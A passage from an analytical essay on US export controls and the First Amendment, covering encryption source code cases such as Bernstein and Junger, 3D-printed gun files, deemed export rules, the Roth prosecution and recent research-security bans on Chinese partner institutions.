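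Source code makes the line hard to draw because it is both an explanation and a tool. Programmers read it to learn how a method works, and a computer can translate it into a running program in seconds. In their brief, Cohn and colleagues cited Harold Abelson and Gerald Sussman, two MIT computer scientists, who argued that people write programs for other people to read as much as for machines to run. They added that code describes an algorithm more precisely than English can. A scientist who had to leave the code out of an electronic article would therefore publish a worse account of the idea.

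Compiled code, the version a machine runs, is a much better example of a tool than source code, because hardly anyone reads it to learn. A rule that controlled compiled programs and freed source code would have respected the difference between explaining and doing, but it would have been nearly useless because anyone with the source code can compile it. To avoid this, the Commerce Department controlled source code too, and so had to distinguish printed code from code on disk, a difference that scanners were already making less important.

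### Published code since 2000

The government relaxed its encryption export controls on 14 January 2000, after Bernstein won in an appeals court and while foreign companies were selling strong encryption. Under the Commerce Department's new rule, anyone could post publicly available encryption source code on the internet without a licence or a technical review. They only had to send the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it. Companies could also export most ordinary consumer encryption products after a single review.

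The notice requirement was minor, but it applied to every volunteer project that included encryption, and a programmer who forgot it broke export law. On 29 March 2021 BIS dropped it for most published source code. It still applies to "non-standard cryptography", meaning encryption that uses proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. Under section 742.15 of the EAR, a programmer who publishes such code must e-mail its web address or a copy to BIS and to a coordinator at the NSA.

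Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR even when anyone can download it. This includes source code for non-standard encryption if its author has not sent the required notice. It also includes a compiled program on the encryption list if the matching source code is not public, even if the company gives the program away. Broad licence exceptions cover most such software, so the company does not need a licence for every download, but it must meet their conditions. Mass-market programs are no longer subject to the EAR once they have been correctly classified and published.

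The table compares the treatment of one strong cipher in five forms. It leaves out military encryption, which stayed under the ITAR.

| Form | Early 1997 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper explaining the cipher | Free | Free |
| Source code printed in a book | Free | Free |
| Source code posted online | Licence for every country except Canada, with some exceptions | Free, with notice if the cryptography is non-standard |
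| Compiled program, source code public | Licence, as for source code | Free, on the same condition as the source code |
| Compiled program, source code secret | Licence, as for source code | Subject to the EAR unless it is published mass-market software |

The current rule is almost the reverse of the one Karn faced. In 1994, printed code could be exported, but the working program remained under control. Now a company can release a working program from control by publishing its source code. The test for encryption has moved close to the publication test that the EAR applies to other unclassified software. A student in Bernstein's position could now post both the paper and the code online, and would have to send the government at most an e-mail.

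## The case against licensing publication at all

A student can post encryption code today because the Commerce Department relaxed its rules in 2000, and the department could tighten them again. Supporters of the fifth view deny that the department ever had the power to license publication. They argue that the distinction between research and products matters only after the government has shown that it may require people to ask permission to publish, and that the American constitution almost never allows such a requirement.

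The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press, and judges distrust a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance, more than a punishment afterwards. A prosecutor has to convince a jury about words that anyone can read, while an official who refuses a licence may not have to convince anyone, and the public never sees what was withheld. Writers who will need the official's approval again also have a reason to leave things out.

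### When a licence to speak can stand

The rule against prior restraints has exceptions. In its 1999 ruling for Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit drew on earlier Supreme Court cases to determine when a licensing scheme is constitutional.

The doctrine applies only if officials are licensing expression. A city could use building permits to punish a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but it so rarely gets the chance that courts don't treat permit laws as censorship. The doctrine can apply to a scheme that regularly requires people to submit their speech to an official for approval.

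Licensing officials' discretion to block publication must have real limits. A law that lets them refuse a licence because it is not "in the public interest" sets none. People can challenge such a law without first applying for a licence, because its existence alone makes some of them censor themselves.

The procedure matters too. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required three safeguards:

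- officials must decide within a short, fixed time;
- the applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a judge;
- the government must go to court to stop the speech, and must prove its case there.

Judges still disagree about whether the last safeguard applies to every kind of licence.

National security provides a separate, very narrow exception. In 1931 the Supreme Court gave the example of a newspaper printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

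### Edler and the French contract

In the 1970s Edler Industries, an American aerospace firm, agreed to help a French company with a tape-wrapping process. The State Department refused the export licences, and Edler sent the information anyway. A trial court fined the firm $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a two-year sentence, suspended on conditions that included ten weekends in custody, according to Judge Ely's 1978 opinion for the appeals court.

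Edler argued that technical advice was speech and that the government could not require a licence for it. The appeals court agreed in part. To avoid a constitutional conflict, it read the arms rules as covering only information "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". If the information also had peaceful uses, prosecutors had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended a military one. Read that way, the rules controlled the act of helping a foreign firm obtain arms. The court ordered a new trial on that basis.

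Three years later Theodore Olson, an assistant attorney general, considered how far this reasoning went when he reviewed the State Department's proposed new definition of technical data in *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981). He thought the department could require a licence from a firm under contract to help a foreign manufacturer, just as the law can punish someone who gives robbers information about a bank. It could probably also require a licence for sales material containing technical data, because courts protect advertising less than other speech.

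Olson reached the opposite conclusion about a university lecturer, or an engineer discussing work at home with foreign friends. They may well know that somebody could take the information abroad and use it in a weapon, but without a direct connection to that use, their speech is at least arguably protected and a licence requirement is presumptively unconstitutional. Olson called this "the difference between conspiracy and assembly, incitement and informing". An exception might apply if the threat was grave and immediate.

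On this reasoning, whether a speaker needs a licence depends on their relationship with the person who will use the knowledge. The professor with the infrared sensor could publish the design without a licence, but might need one to explain the same design to a Shanghai manufacturer that had hired her.

The Justice Department had suggested another solution in its 1978 review of the cryptography rules. The State Department could keep the rules' broad coverage if it set more precise standards for refusing a licence and had to seek prompt court review of every refusal. The 1980 draft did not provide for that review. Olson advised the State Department to narrow the rules itself rather than wait for a court to do it.

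### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* was preparing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. An editor sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from the moment it is created, and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

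In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he found that it explained concepts nobody had published before, relying partly on Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written publicly about the weapon. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, and Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one faster.

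Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which people could later restore, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. Citing this "disparity of risk", he compared publishing the article to publishing troop movements in wartime and barred the magazine from printing the technical parts. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and their release threatened little more than embarrassment, and because Congress had passed a law against disclosing the information in the article.

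The government did have to go to court and produce evidence, which is more than an export office has to do when it refuses a licence. The weak point in Warren's reasoning is the word "immediate". A troopship can sink the next day, whereas the harm he feared depended on another country spending years on a weapons programme. If speeding up such a programme counts as immediate harm, publishing a good deal of physics might count too. His comparison of risks also gets easier to satisfy as the imagined disaster gets worse, however unlikely it is. Yet a test that requires immediate danger would rarely stop publication of a recipe for a weapon that takes time to build, even a very dangerous one. Warren cited a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that genetic engineering might one day raise the same problem.

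The injunction lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, identifying published sources that gave the secret away. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government gave up, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. The encyclopedia reports that the appeals court vacated the injunction, while the entry for 1 October in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) reads "dismissed". Either way, no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning.

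Warren had also written a second opinion when the magazine asked him to lift the injunction. The government classified it, and the defendants could not read it.

### Bernstein wins

The arms rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in 1995 controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short string of characters from which nobody can practically recover the message. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd and designed his program, Snuffle, to show how to build an encryption system from any good hash function. The code he sent to the State Department filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

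Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, in the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. Later that year she held that the arms export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. By then the government was moving control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules as well, and Patel struck those down in 1997.

On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld the district judge's ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that the rules put almost no limit on officials' discretion. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department, which had no firm deadline for deciding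 the appeal, but could not challenge the final decision in court.

The harder question was whether source code counts as expression. Fletcher relied on testimony from cryptographers, who use code much as mathematicians use equations, to state a method exactly and let others test it. The government replied that it was controlling only what the code did. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until somebody compiles it, and that code does not lose its protection as expression because it also has a practical function. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government the power to license speech.

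The ruling did not hold that all code is speech. Fletcher wrote that much software is not expressive, and she did not decide whether compiled programs are. The government had not argued that Snuffle fell within the national security exception. The court also did not rule out every licence for encryption code, so a scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review might have passed. The judges still left Patel's whole order in place, including its effect on devices and technology, because they were unwilling to rewrite the regulations line by line.

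### Judge Nelson's dissent

Judge Thomas Nelson agreed that Bernstein used code to convey ideas, but thought the court could infer little from this about encryption source code in general. People write it to make a computer encrypt. Code that is ready to compile needs only a few keystrokes to become a working program, so Nelson regarded it as a building tool. Most people who obtain it want to keep their messages private and have neither the ability nor the wish to read it.

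Nelson saw exporting the code as conduct, like shipping an encryption device. Many kinds of conduct can occasionally express something, but that doesn't make every law about them a law about speech. The rules covered both hardware and software but exempted printed articles, even those containing the same code, which a government trying to suppress ideas would hardly have done. Nelson concluded that Bernstein should not have been able to have the rules struck down for everyone. He thought Bernstein should instead have argued that they were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, and that he might well have won.

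Judge Myron Bright, whose vote gave Fletcher her majority, agreed that source code also controls computers and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that respect. He suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

Nelson's account fits a company selling encryption software much better than Fletcher's does. Evidence about how academics use code seems a poor reason to free such a company from licensing. But Nelson's remedy would have left each scientist to bring a separate lawsuit, and most would probably have kept quiet instead. Courts let people challenge a licensing law as a whole to prevent that silence. The government also weakened Nelson's argument by offering no evidence against Bernstein's experts and saying it would control the code regardless of the ideas it conveyed.

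### The ruling disappears

The government asked for a rehearing of *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* on 21 June (Justice Department, *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision*, 1999). On 30 September, in a brief order by Chief Judge Hug (1999), the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the May opinion.

The larger group of judges never ruled. While the rehearing was pending, the government promised new regulations. Shari Steele of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that officials still planned to review source code before export. The January 2000 rule relaxed the controls more than she had expected, and on 26 January the court sent the case back to the original three judges to consider the change, according to *Bernstein case remanded to panel* by Bernstein's lawyer, Cohn (2000).

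The case eventually returned to the district court. Bernstein had beaten two versions of the rules, and in January 2002 he amended his complaint to argue that the third, milder version was still a prior restraint. In July 2003 the court found that he lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury that lets someone sue, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

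### Junger and the musical score

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export his printed textbook freely but would need a licence for the software. A district court ruled against him in 1998, and Nelson quoted its opinion at length.

In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. Courts would consider what the code does at the next step, when deciding whether the government had a good enough reason to regulate it. The judges chose intermediate scrutiny for that step, which allows a rule that serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and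 restricts no more speech than it needs to.

The Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the district court without applying this test itself, because the January rule had replaced the one Junger was challenging. Junger, quoted in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, considered his own case, not Bernstein's, the leading authority that programs are protected speech.

Software can be protected as speech and still be illegal to distribute. In 2001 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. It accepted that the code was speech between programmers, but applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban because the law was aimed at what the software did.

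### Files that print guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2013 the State Department told it to take files down while officials decided whether the ITAR covered them, and in 2015 the company sued. A federal judge refused to suspend the rules while the case went on. The Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal in 2016 without deciding whether the files were protected speech. The majority reasoned that publication might do permanent harm, because nobody could recall the files once they were online, while a delay would do only temporary harm. Warren had compared the risks in a similar way. The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, and a federal rule in 2020 moved control of such files to the Commerce Department.

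States then tried to stop the company. New Jersey's attorney general ordered it to stop supplying its files to residents in July 2018, and that November the state made it a crime to give anyone there files that can program a printer to make a gun, unless the recipient was a licensed manufacturer. Courts in Texas and New Jersey spent years disputing which of them should hear the challenge. The Fifth Circuit held that a Texas judge had been wrong to transfer the case but that it could only ask for the case back, and the New Jersey court declined to return it.

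On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment can cover code but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Judge Krause (2026) rejected the comparison with music because playing a score is always expressive, while a program can do a job without communicating anything. She noted that robbing a bank would also teach people how to rob one, but nobody has a right to do that.

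Courts must therefore examine how the particular code works, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what it is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. Krause found that Defense Distributed's complaint answered hardly any of these questions. It listed file formats and "files concerning" the Liberator without explaining what was in them. The judges could not rule out that some contained the pistol's history, which the New Jersey law does not cover. The trial judge had invited the company to add the missing facts and it had refused, so the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal without considering prior restraint.

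Supporters of the fifth view want to examine the licence first, but under Krause's approach a publisher must first show that its code expresses something. That is close to asking whether the work is research or a product. Bernstein, who had experts explaining why cryptographers publish code, would probably have passed this test, but a company posting files mainly for people to use might not. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling nevertheless improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, depending on how expressive judges find it.

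In its *Petition and Appendix* (2026), Defense Distributed asks the Supreme Court to hear its case, arguing that the appeals courts are split over when the First Amendment covers code. Its earlier *Application for Extension* (2026) objected to making publishers prove "expressiveness" file by file. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The justices requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

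### What binds a court today

*Junger* is binding in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, and *Edler*'s narrow reading of the arms rules is still a precedent in the Ninth. In 1976, two years before the *Edler* ruling, Congress had replaced the statute the court interpreted, but Olson thought the changes made no difference to the court's reading. The Third Circuit's test binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein* isn't binding, although judges still cite it, and Krause called it "illuminating". Patel and Warren ruled as trial judges, so other courts may follow or ignore their decisions. The Justice Department's opinions were advice to the executive branch.

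No appellate judgment now in force has struck down an export control on publication, mainly because officials kept changing the rules or settling before a final ruling. They may have been avoiding a defeat that would have limited what they could regulate. In 2000, though, they also had commercial reasons to relax the encryption rules, and the change gave cryptographers most of what Bernstein wanted.

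The constitutional argument has worked mainly as a threat that gave officials a reason to write generous exclusions for published work, but researchers depend on those exclusions staying in the regulations. If the Commerce Department again required a licence for posting source code, a programmer in Ohio could rely on *Junger* to show that the code was speech, but she would have no binding appellate ruling that the licence was unlawful.

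## The case for a line drawn by who receives the knowledge

Theodore Olson thought that whether a speaker needed a licence depended on the speaker's relationship with the eventual user of the knowledge. The sixth view similarly holds that the rules should depend on who is learning, because an allied engineer who learns how to make a radar component does no harm, while a rival's engineer might.

Restricting who receives the knowledge leaves scientists free to choose their subjects and to publish. It also fits the Corson panel's belief that valuable know-how passes mainly between people who work side by side. American law first applied the idea by treating the sharing of controlled knowledge with foreigners inside the country as an export. More recently, it has barred federally funded researchers from working with certain institutions.

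### From intent to nationality

The American Vacuum Society learned in 1980 that a conversation inside the United States could count as an export. Until 1994, the dual-use regulations described sharing information in this way as an export when the person sharing it knew or intended that it would go abroad. The Commerce Department then dropped that condition, and any release of controlled technology to a foreign national became an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) traces the change to companies that wanted clearer wording. The new text reflected the idea that foreigners may eventually take what they have learned home.

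The new rule was easier to apply, since employers no longer had to guess what a colleague might do with a drawing. It was also much blunter, because it used the colleague's nationality as a proxy for his intentions. Permanent residents were exempt, apparently because officials assumed they had committed themselves to the United States. The inspector general pointed out that permanent residents can keep that status indefinitely without becoming citizens, and can travel home whenever they like.

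In fiscal year 2003, BIS handled 12,446 export license applications, of which 846 were for deemed exports. Four technology companies filed more than 60% of the deemed export applications. Officials refused nine of the 846. Universities seldom applied, because they believed the fundamental research exclusion covered nearly everything they did.

### The dispute over laboratory equipment

The department's inspector general thought the universities were wrong. A project's results might be free of controls, but a foreign student who worked on it also learned to run the laboratory's machines, and some of those machines were on the control list. For example, the list covered technology for fermenters of 20 litres or more because they could be used to make biological weapons. Two of the nine universities the inspectors visited had fermenters of 250 and 300 litres, which any student or employee could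 usually use. Most of the institutions had never considered that teaching a foreign student to operate a machine might be an export.

The legal argument was over the word "and" in the regulations, which defined the "use" of an item as its operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. Some senior BIS officials took this to mean that information was controlled only if it covered all six activities. The inspector general replied that hardly anyone does all six, so the control would almost never apply, and proposed changing "and" to "or". He also wanted licences to depend on country of birth. The existing rule treated an engineer born in Iran who had become a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

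The inspector general also argued that journals' screening of papers for dangerous details "may come too late" if someone from a country of concern had been on the research team.

In March 2005 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on these ideas in its *Revision and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements*. It received 311 comments, including some from 88 academic institutions, and nearly all opposed the birthplace rule. Universities feared that a foreign student would need a licence just to operate a listed instrument. Hardy had warned that even if few cases needed a licence, a university would have to find out which foreigners used which machines, and how, to identify those cases. The Council on Governmental Relations complained in its *Comment letter on Department of Commerce recommendations on deemed export controls* that the inspector general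 had no evidence that visa screening and classification were inadequate. Other commenters noted that he had not found any illegal transfers of "use" technology.

BIS withdrew the proposals in May 2006. It reasoned in its notice (Federal Register, 2006) that people show allegiance by taking a new citizenship or residency, whereas birthplace is only a matter of geography. It kept the "and" joining the definition's six activities because only someone who knew about all six would know enough to copy or improve the machine, which was the Cold War worry behind the definition. Universities did not get everything they wanted, since BIS repeated that controlled technology released to a foreigner during fundamental research might still need a licence.

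Under the reading that BIS chose, two students could each learn about three of the activities and then compare notes, and neither would need a licence. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which the Commerce Department set up in 2006 to review the whole system, pointed out this gap in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007).

### A test of loyalty

Norman Augustine, the retired head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, chaired the committee, whose members came from universities, industry and government. They concluded unanimously that the country needed an entirely new approach. Other countries now led in fields such as polymer composites and solar energy, so a rival that was refused American knowledge could often get it elsewhere. Among the members of the multilateral export control regimes, only the United States required licenses for deemed exports. The others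 relied largely on visas, intelligence and intellectual property law.

The committee counted only 24 refusals in five years, out of roughly 900 applications a year. The licences may still have been useful, because many came with conditions, such as keeping an employee away from defence contracts. But the inspector general had found that BIS never visited companies to check whether they obeyed those conditions. The committee also noted that prosecutors had brought only one deemed export case to trial, and that most of the export violations it knew of involved American citizens, whom the rule does not cover.

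The Deemed Export Advisory Committee still wanted control to depend on the recipient. The first of its seven proposed steps was to judge the person's probable loyalty from their birthplace, citizenship, earlier countries of residence, and past and present activities. The existing rule treated someone who grew up in Iran and recently became British the same as someone who had left Iran for Britain as a baby. The later steps covered the knowledge, including its military importance and whether it was available elsewhere. Companies and universities that qualified as "Trusted Entities" would be able to share less sensitive knowledge among their own staff without separate licences.

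Judging each person individually is fairer than judging by passport, but it takes far more work and gives officials a great deal of discretion. The committee acknowledged that the intelligence agencies would need a larger role and more people with scientific training. Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* reported that BIS began discussing the recommendations with other agencies in February 2008. Twelve business organisations questioned whether the recommendations were practical, according to the National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008). The rule still goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

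### The professor and the drone

J. Reece Roth, an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee, studied plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost electrons. He and a former student, Daniel Sherman, had published a paper on using plasma devices to change how air flows over a surface. Sherman helped run Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small Knoxville company in which Roth owned a minority share. In 2004 the Air Force hired the company to design plasma devices that could steer a small military drone, and Roth worked on the project as a consultant.

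The university joined for the second phase of the work, which involved testing the devices. Roth proposed two of his graduate students for it: Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. The company told the Air Force that it did not plan to use any foreign citizens. The subcontract Roth signed barred foreign nationals from the project and acknowledged that the work was subject to export controls, according to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011).

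At first the team tried to split the work so that Bonds would handle controlled data at the company and Dai would work at the university without seeing it. But according to the United States Attorney's *Government's Trial Brief*, the company began sending Bonds's weekly reports to Dai in about July 2005, with Roth's consent. That autumn the company installed a device in the university laboratory to measure the force the plasma produced. Dai used it routinely, and Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian student, was shown how it worked.

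In May 2006 Roth asked to have Nourgostar replace Dai, who was about to graduate. The university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, then discovered that Dai had been working without a licence. She told Roth that the project was controlled and warned him not to disclose anything about it on a coming trip to China. Roth went there to lecture and took a weekly report in his luggage and other project files on his laptop and a flash drive. He also had Dai e-mail him a draft of their joint paper through a Chinese professor's account. Customs officers who searched him on his return found a printed copy of Witherspoon's warning.

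A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 illegal exports under the arms rules. He received four years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. On appeal he argued that the data were not military because the team planned to test the devices on a commercially available aircraft first. The Sixth Circuit ruled that the controls cover every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the data were on the munitions list.

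The fundamental research exclusion did not decide Roth's appeal, but the terms of the ITAR, the arms regulations, show where he lost its protection. His earlier paper was already public. Air Force funding did not by itself rule out the exclusion, even though it came from the Pentagon's applied research budget, because applied research can be fundamental. The university's part of the work stopped qualifying when Roth and the university signed a subcontract that restricted access to the project. After that, Dai's measurements were controlled as soon as he made them, regardless of any plan to publish them. The company's own work never qualified, since the ITAR exclusion is only for universities.

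Bonds could lawfully read reports that Dai could not. According to the trial brief, at least ten of the 15 export charges concerned things that the two foreign students saw or used in Knoxville. Nobody opened the files on Roth's laptop and flash drive in China. Prosecutors did not have to show that China or Iran had gained anything, so the case is much better evidence of how the law works than of how much harm it prevents.

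### Choosing partners

Roth's students needed licences because the contract had taken the project out of the exclusion. Most university research stays within the exclusion, so deemed export rules do little to stop a foreign government from learning from it. Since 2021 the United States has addressed this through "research security", conditions on federal funding that leave researchers free to publish their results.

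President Trump set the policy on 14 January 2021 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). The Biden administration kept it and wrote the guidance for implementing it. The guidance describes research security as protecting research from misappropriation, foreign government interference and related breaches of research integrity. It includes integrity because agencies had first treated the problem as one of dishonesty. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health set up a working group after finding that some researchers had broken its rules in ways that involved foreign actors. The Congressional Research Service notes that the resulting policies deal with relationships and behaviour, whereas export controls and classification deal with information.

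At first agencies mostly collected disclosures and weighed the risks of each project. The House Select Committee on China, chaired by the Republican John Moolenaar, pressed for firmer rules. In September 2025 it reported that about 1,400 papers from Pentagon-funded research, published between June 2023 and June 2025, involved Chinese partners. Just over half involved institutions tied to China's defence research and industry, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2026).

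The Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, responded with a memorandum dated 9 December 2025. It stopped fundamental research grants to companies that the department lists as Chinese military companies operating in the United States, and ordered damage assessments of some of the cases the committee had raised. The department also said it would do more spot checks of grants and set up a shared database of risk reviews.

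By April 2026 the Pentagon's rules for fundamental research grants went further and barred collaboration with any institution on a US government restricted list, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026). In July the department expanded one such list, required by Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law, to 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. *Pentagon expands blacklist* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the additions include Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading civilian universities. Researchers with Pentagon money may not work with listed institutions or use their equipment. The department said it had confirmed that all 130 engaged in activities that made the misuse of American research more likely, but did not give its evidence against each one.

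In August the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their academic, financial and research ties with Chinese entities of concern. Many of these universities had appeared in investigations by the House Select Committee on China, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026).

The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine, announced a similar ban in July. Its grants will no longer pay for work with restricted institutions. The lead researchers on a grant will also not be allowed to hold posts at those institutions, take research money from them or collaborate with them on the funded project. The foundation had previously weighed the security risks of collaboration against its benefits (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). A bill from Moolenaar would apply the same rule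 to every federal agency.

### The committee and the universities

The House Select Committee on China argues that taxpayers should not pay for research that helps to build China's military, and that a university with ties to that military is a poor partner whatever the subject of the paper. It also thinks voluntary caution has failed. It complains that most American research universities did not ban such partnerships themselves despite repeated warnings, and says that some of its investigations found efforts to hide relationships or give officials incomplete information.

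A ban is also easier to apply, because a researcher can check whether a name is on the list. Few university offices are equipped to judge each partnership separately, and a scientist who wants a project to go ahead is not the best person to do it.

The universities' arguments from the deemed export dispute apply here too. The universities said that foreign researchers were essential to American science and that visible suspicion would drive talented people elsewhere. They also wanted evidence that existing safeguards had failed before the government added new ones. Augustine's committee agreed with much of this and argued that the United States would usually gain more from taking part in the worldwide creation of knowledge than from guarding what it produced alone.

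*Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by the international law firm Mayer Brown, warns that the new conditions may also expose universities to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who defraud it. The firm still thinks universities can collaborate with foreign scientists if they check partners early.

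### What a ban on co-authors can protect

The obvious objection is that the paper will be published anyway. A professor with a Pentagon grant for infrared sensors may no longer work with a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong, but that colleague can read her article once it is published.

The colleague loses access to the rest of the project. Co-authors see raw data, failed attempts and half-finished designs, often months before publication. They visit the laboratory, use its equipment and help decide what to study next. This access could matter a good deal for sensors, since articles seldom explain how to make them. But a mathematician who works on a theorem with a colleague abroad may share almost nothing that the finished proof leaves out.

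The committee's evidence does not distinguish between these cases. A published paper shows that people worked together, but not what they learned from each other. Sorting papers by partner also groups a soil chemistry study with one on missile materials if the same university took part in both. The Pentagon's damage assessments could provide better evidence if they establish what the Chinese partners learned that was not in the papers.

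Knowledge also flows both ways in joint projects. Some critics of these projects say that Chinese partners do not always share their data, in which case the United States loses less by stopping. Where they do share, a ban means that American researchers lose early access to Chinese results and, like their former partners, have to wait for publication. An institution cut off from American partners can also look for others in Europe or Japan.

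Bans on institutions also miss some of the closest contact. A Fudan professor may not join a Pentagon-funded project, but a recent Fudan graduate who gets a visa and enrols in an American doctoral programme could apparently spend five years in the same laboratory. If the research is fundamental, the deemed export rule does not stop her from learning everything the project discovers. The inspector general was concerned about people like her in 2004, and the new bans do not address that concern.

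A simpler defence is that a government may reasonably decline to fund work with an institution that serves a rival's army, even if no secret would change hands. That justifies refusing the money, but it does not show that the refusal protects any knowledge. The Corson panel's proposal was better suited to protecting knowledge because it would have let agencies bar certain foreign citizens only from the few projects that met all four of the panel's conditions, while the Pentagon's ban applies to soil chemistry as well as sensors.

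## Has the boundary moved, or have controls gone around it?

The Pentagon's ban on certain research partners did not change the text of the fundamental research exclusion. Since about 2001, universities have complained more broadly that the government keeps promising to leave open research alone while its agencies restrict it in other ways. If they are right, the evidence should be found more in contracts, labels and exceptions than in the definition of fundamental research.

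### The wording since 1985

The White House directive of 1985 covered only federally funded research. The export regulations also covered companies' own research, though on stricter terms. The Commerce Department issued the longest-lasting version in March 1996, and BIS was still printing it, with amendments, in July 2012. Under it, research at an accredited American university "normally" counted as fundamental, while a company's research counted only once its staff were free to publish "without restriction or delay" on proprietary or security grounds.

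In June 2016 BIS replaced these separate rules with the single test that applies today. It said in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 2016) that it did not intend the new wording to change the scope of the exclusion.

| | Directive 189 (1985) | EAR, 1996 to 2016 | EAR since September 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Science and engineering | Science and engineering | Science, engineering and mathematics |
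| Kind of research | Basic and applied | Basic and applied | Any, if scientists ordinarily publish the results |
| Who benefits | Federally funded colleges, universities and laboratories | Universities, federal laboratories and companies, under separate rules | Everyone, under one rule |
| Effect of security terms in a government contract | Agencies should classify instead, unless a statute provides otherwise | Exclusion lost for exports that break the terms | Exclusion lost until researchers satisfy the terms and can publish freely |

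BIS asked the public to choose between the directive's definition and a shorter one. Thirteen commenters generally favoured something shorter, and seven wanted to keep the directive's wording. BIS dropped "basic" and "applied" because defining them would add layers of interpretation without changing the result.

Most of the other changes left the exclusion as it was or widened it. Companies no longer lose it because publication is delayed, after one commenter pointed out that papers are often late for reasons unrelated to their content. The definition of "published" now mentions posting on the internet and no longer caps the price at the cost of copying and distribution. Eleven commenters asked BIS to keep the sentence presuming that university research is fundamental. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2016) that the presumption still existed but had never been the test for whether a project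 qualified, and it moved the sentence to the questions and answers on its website.

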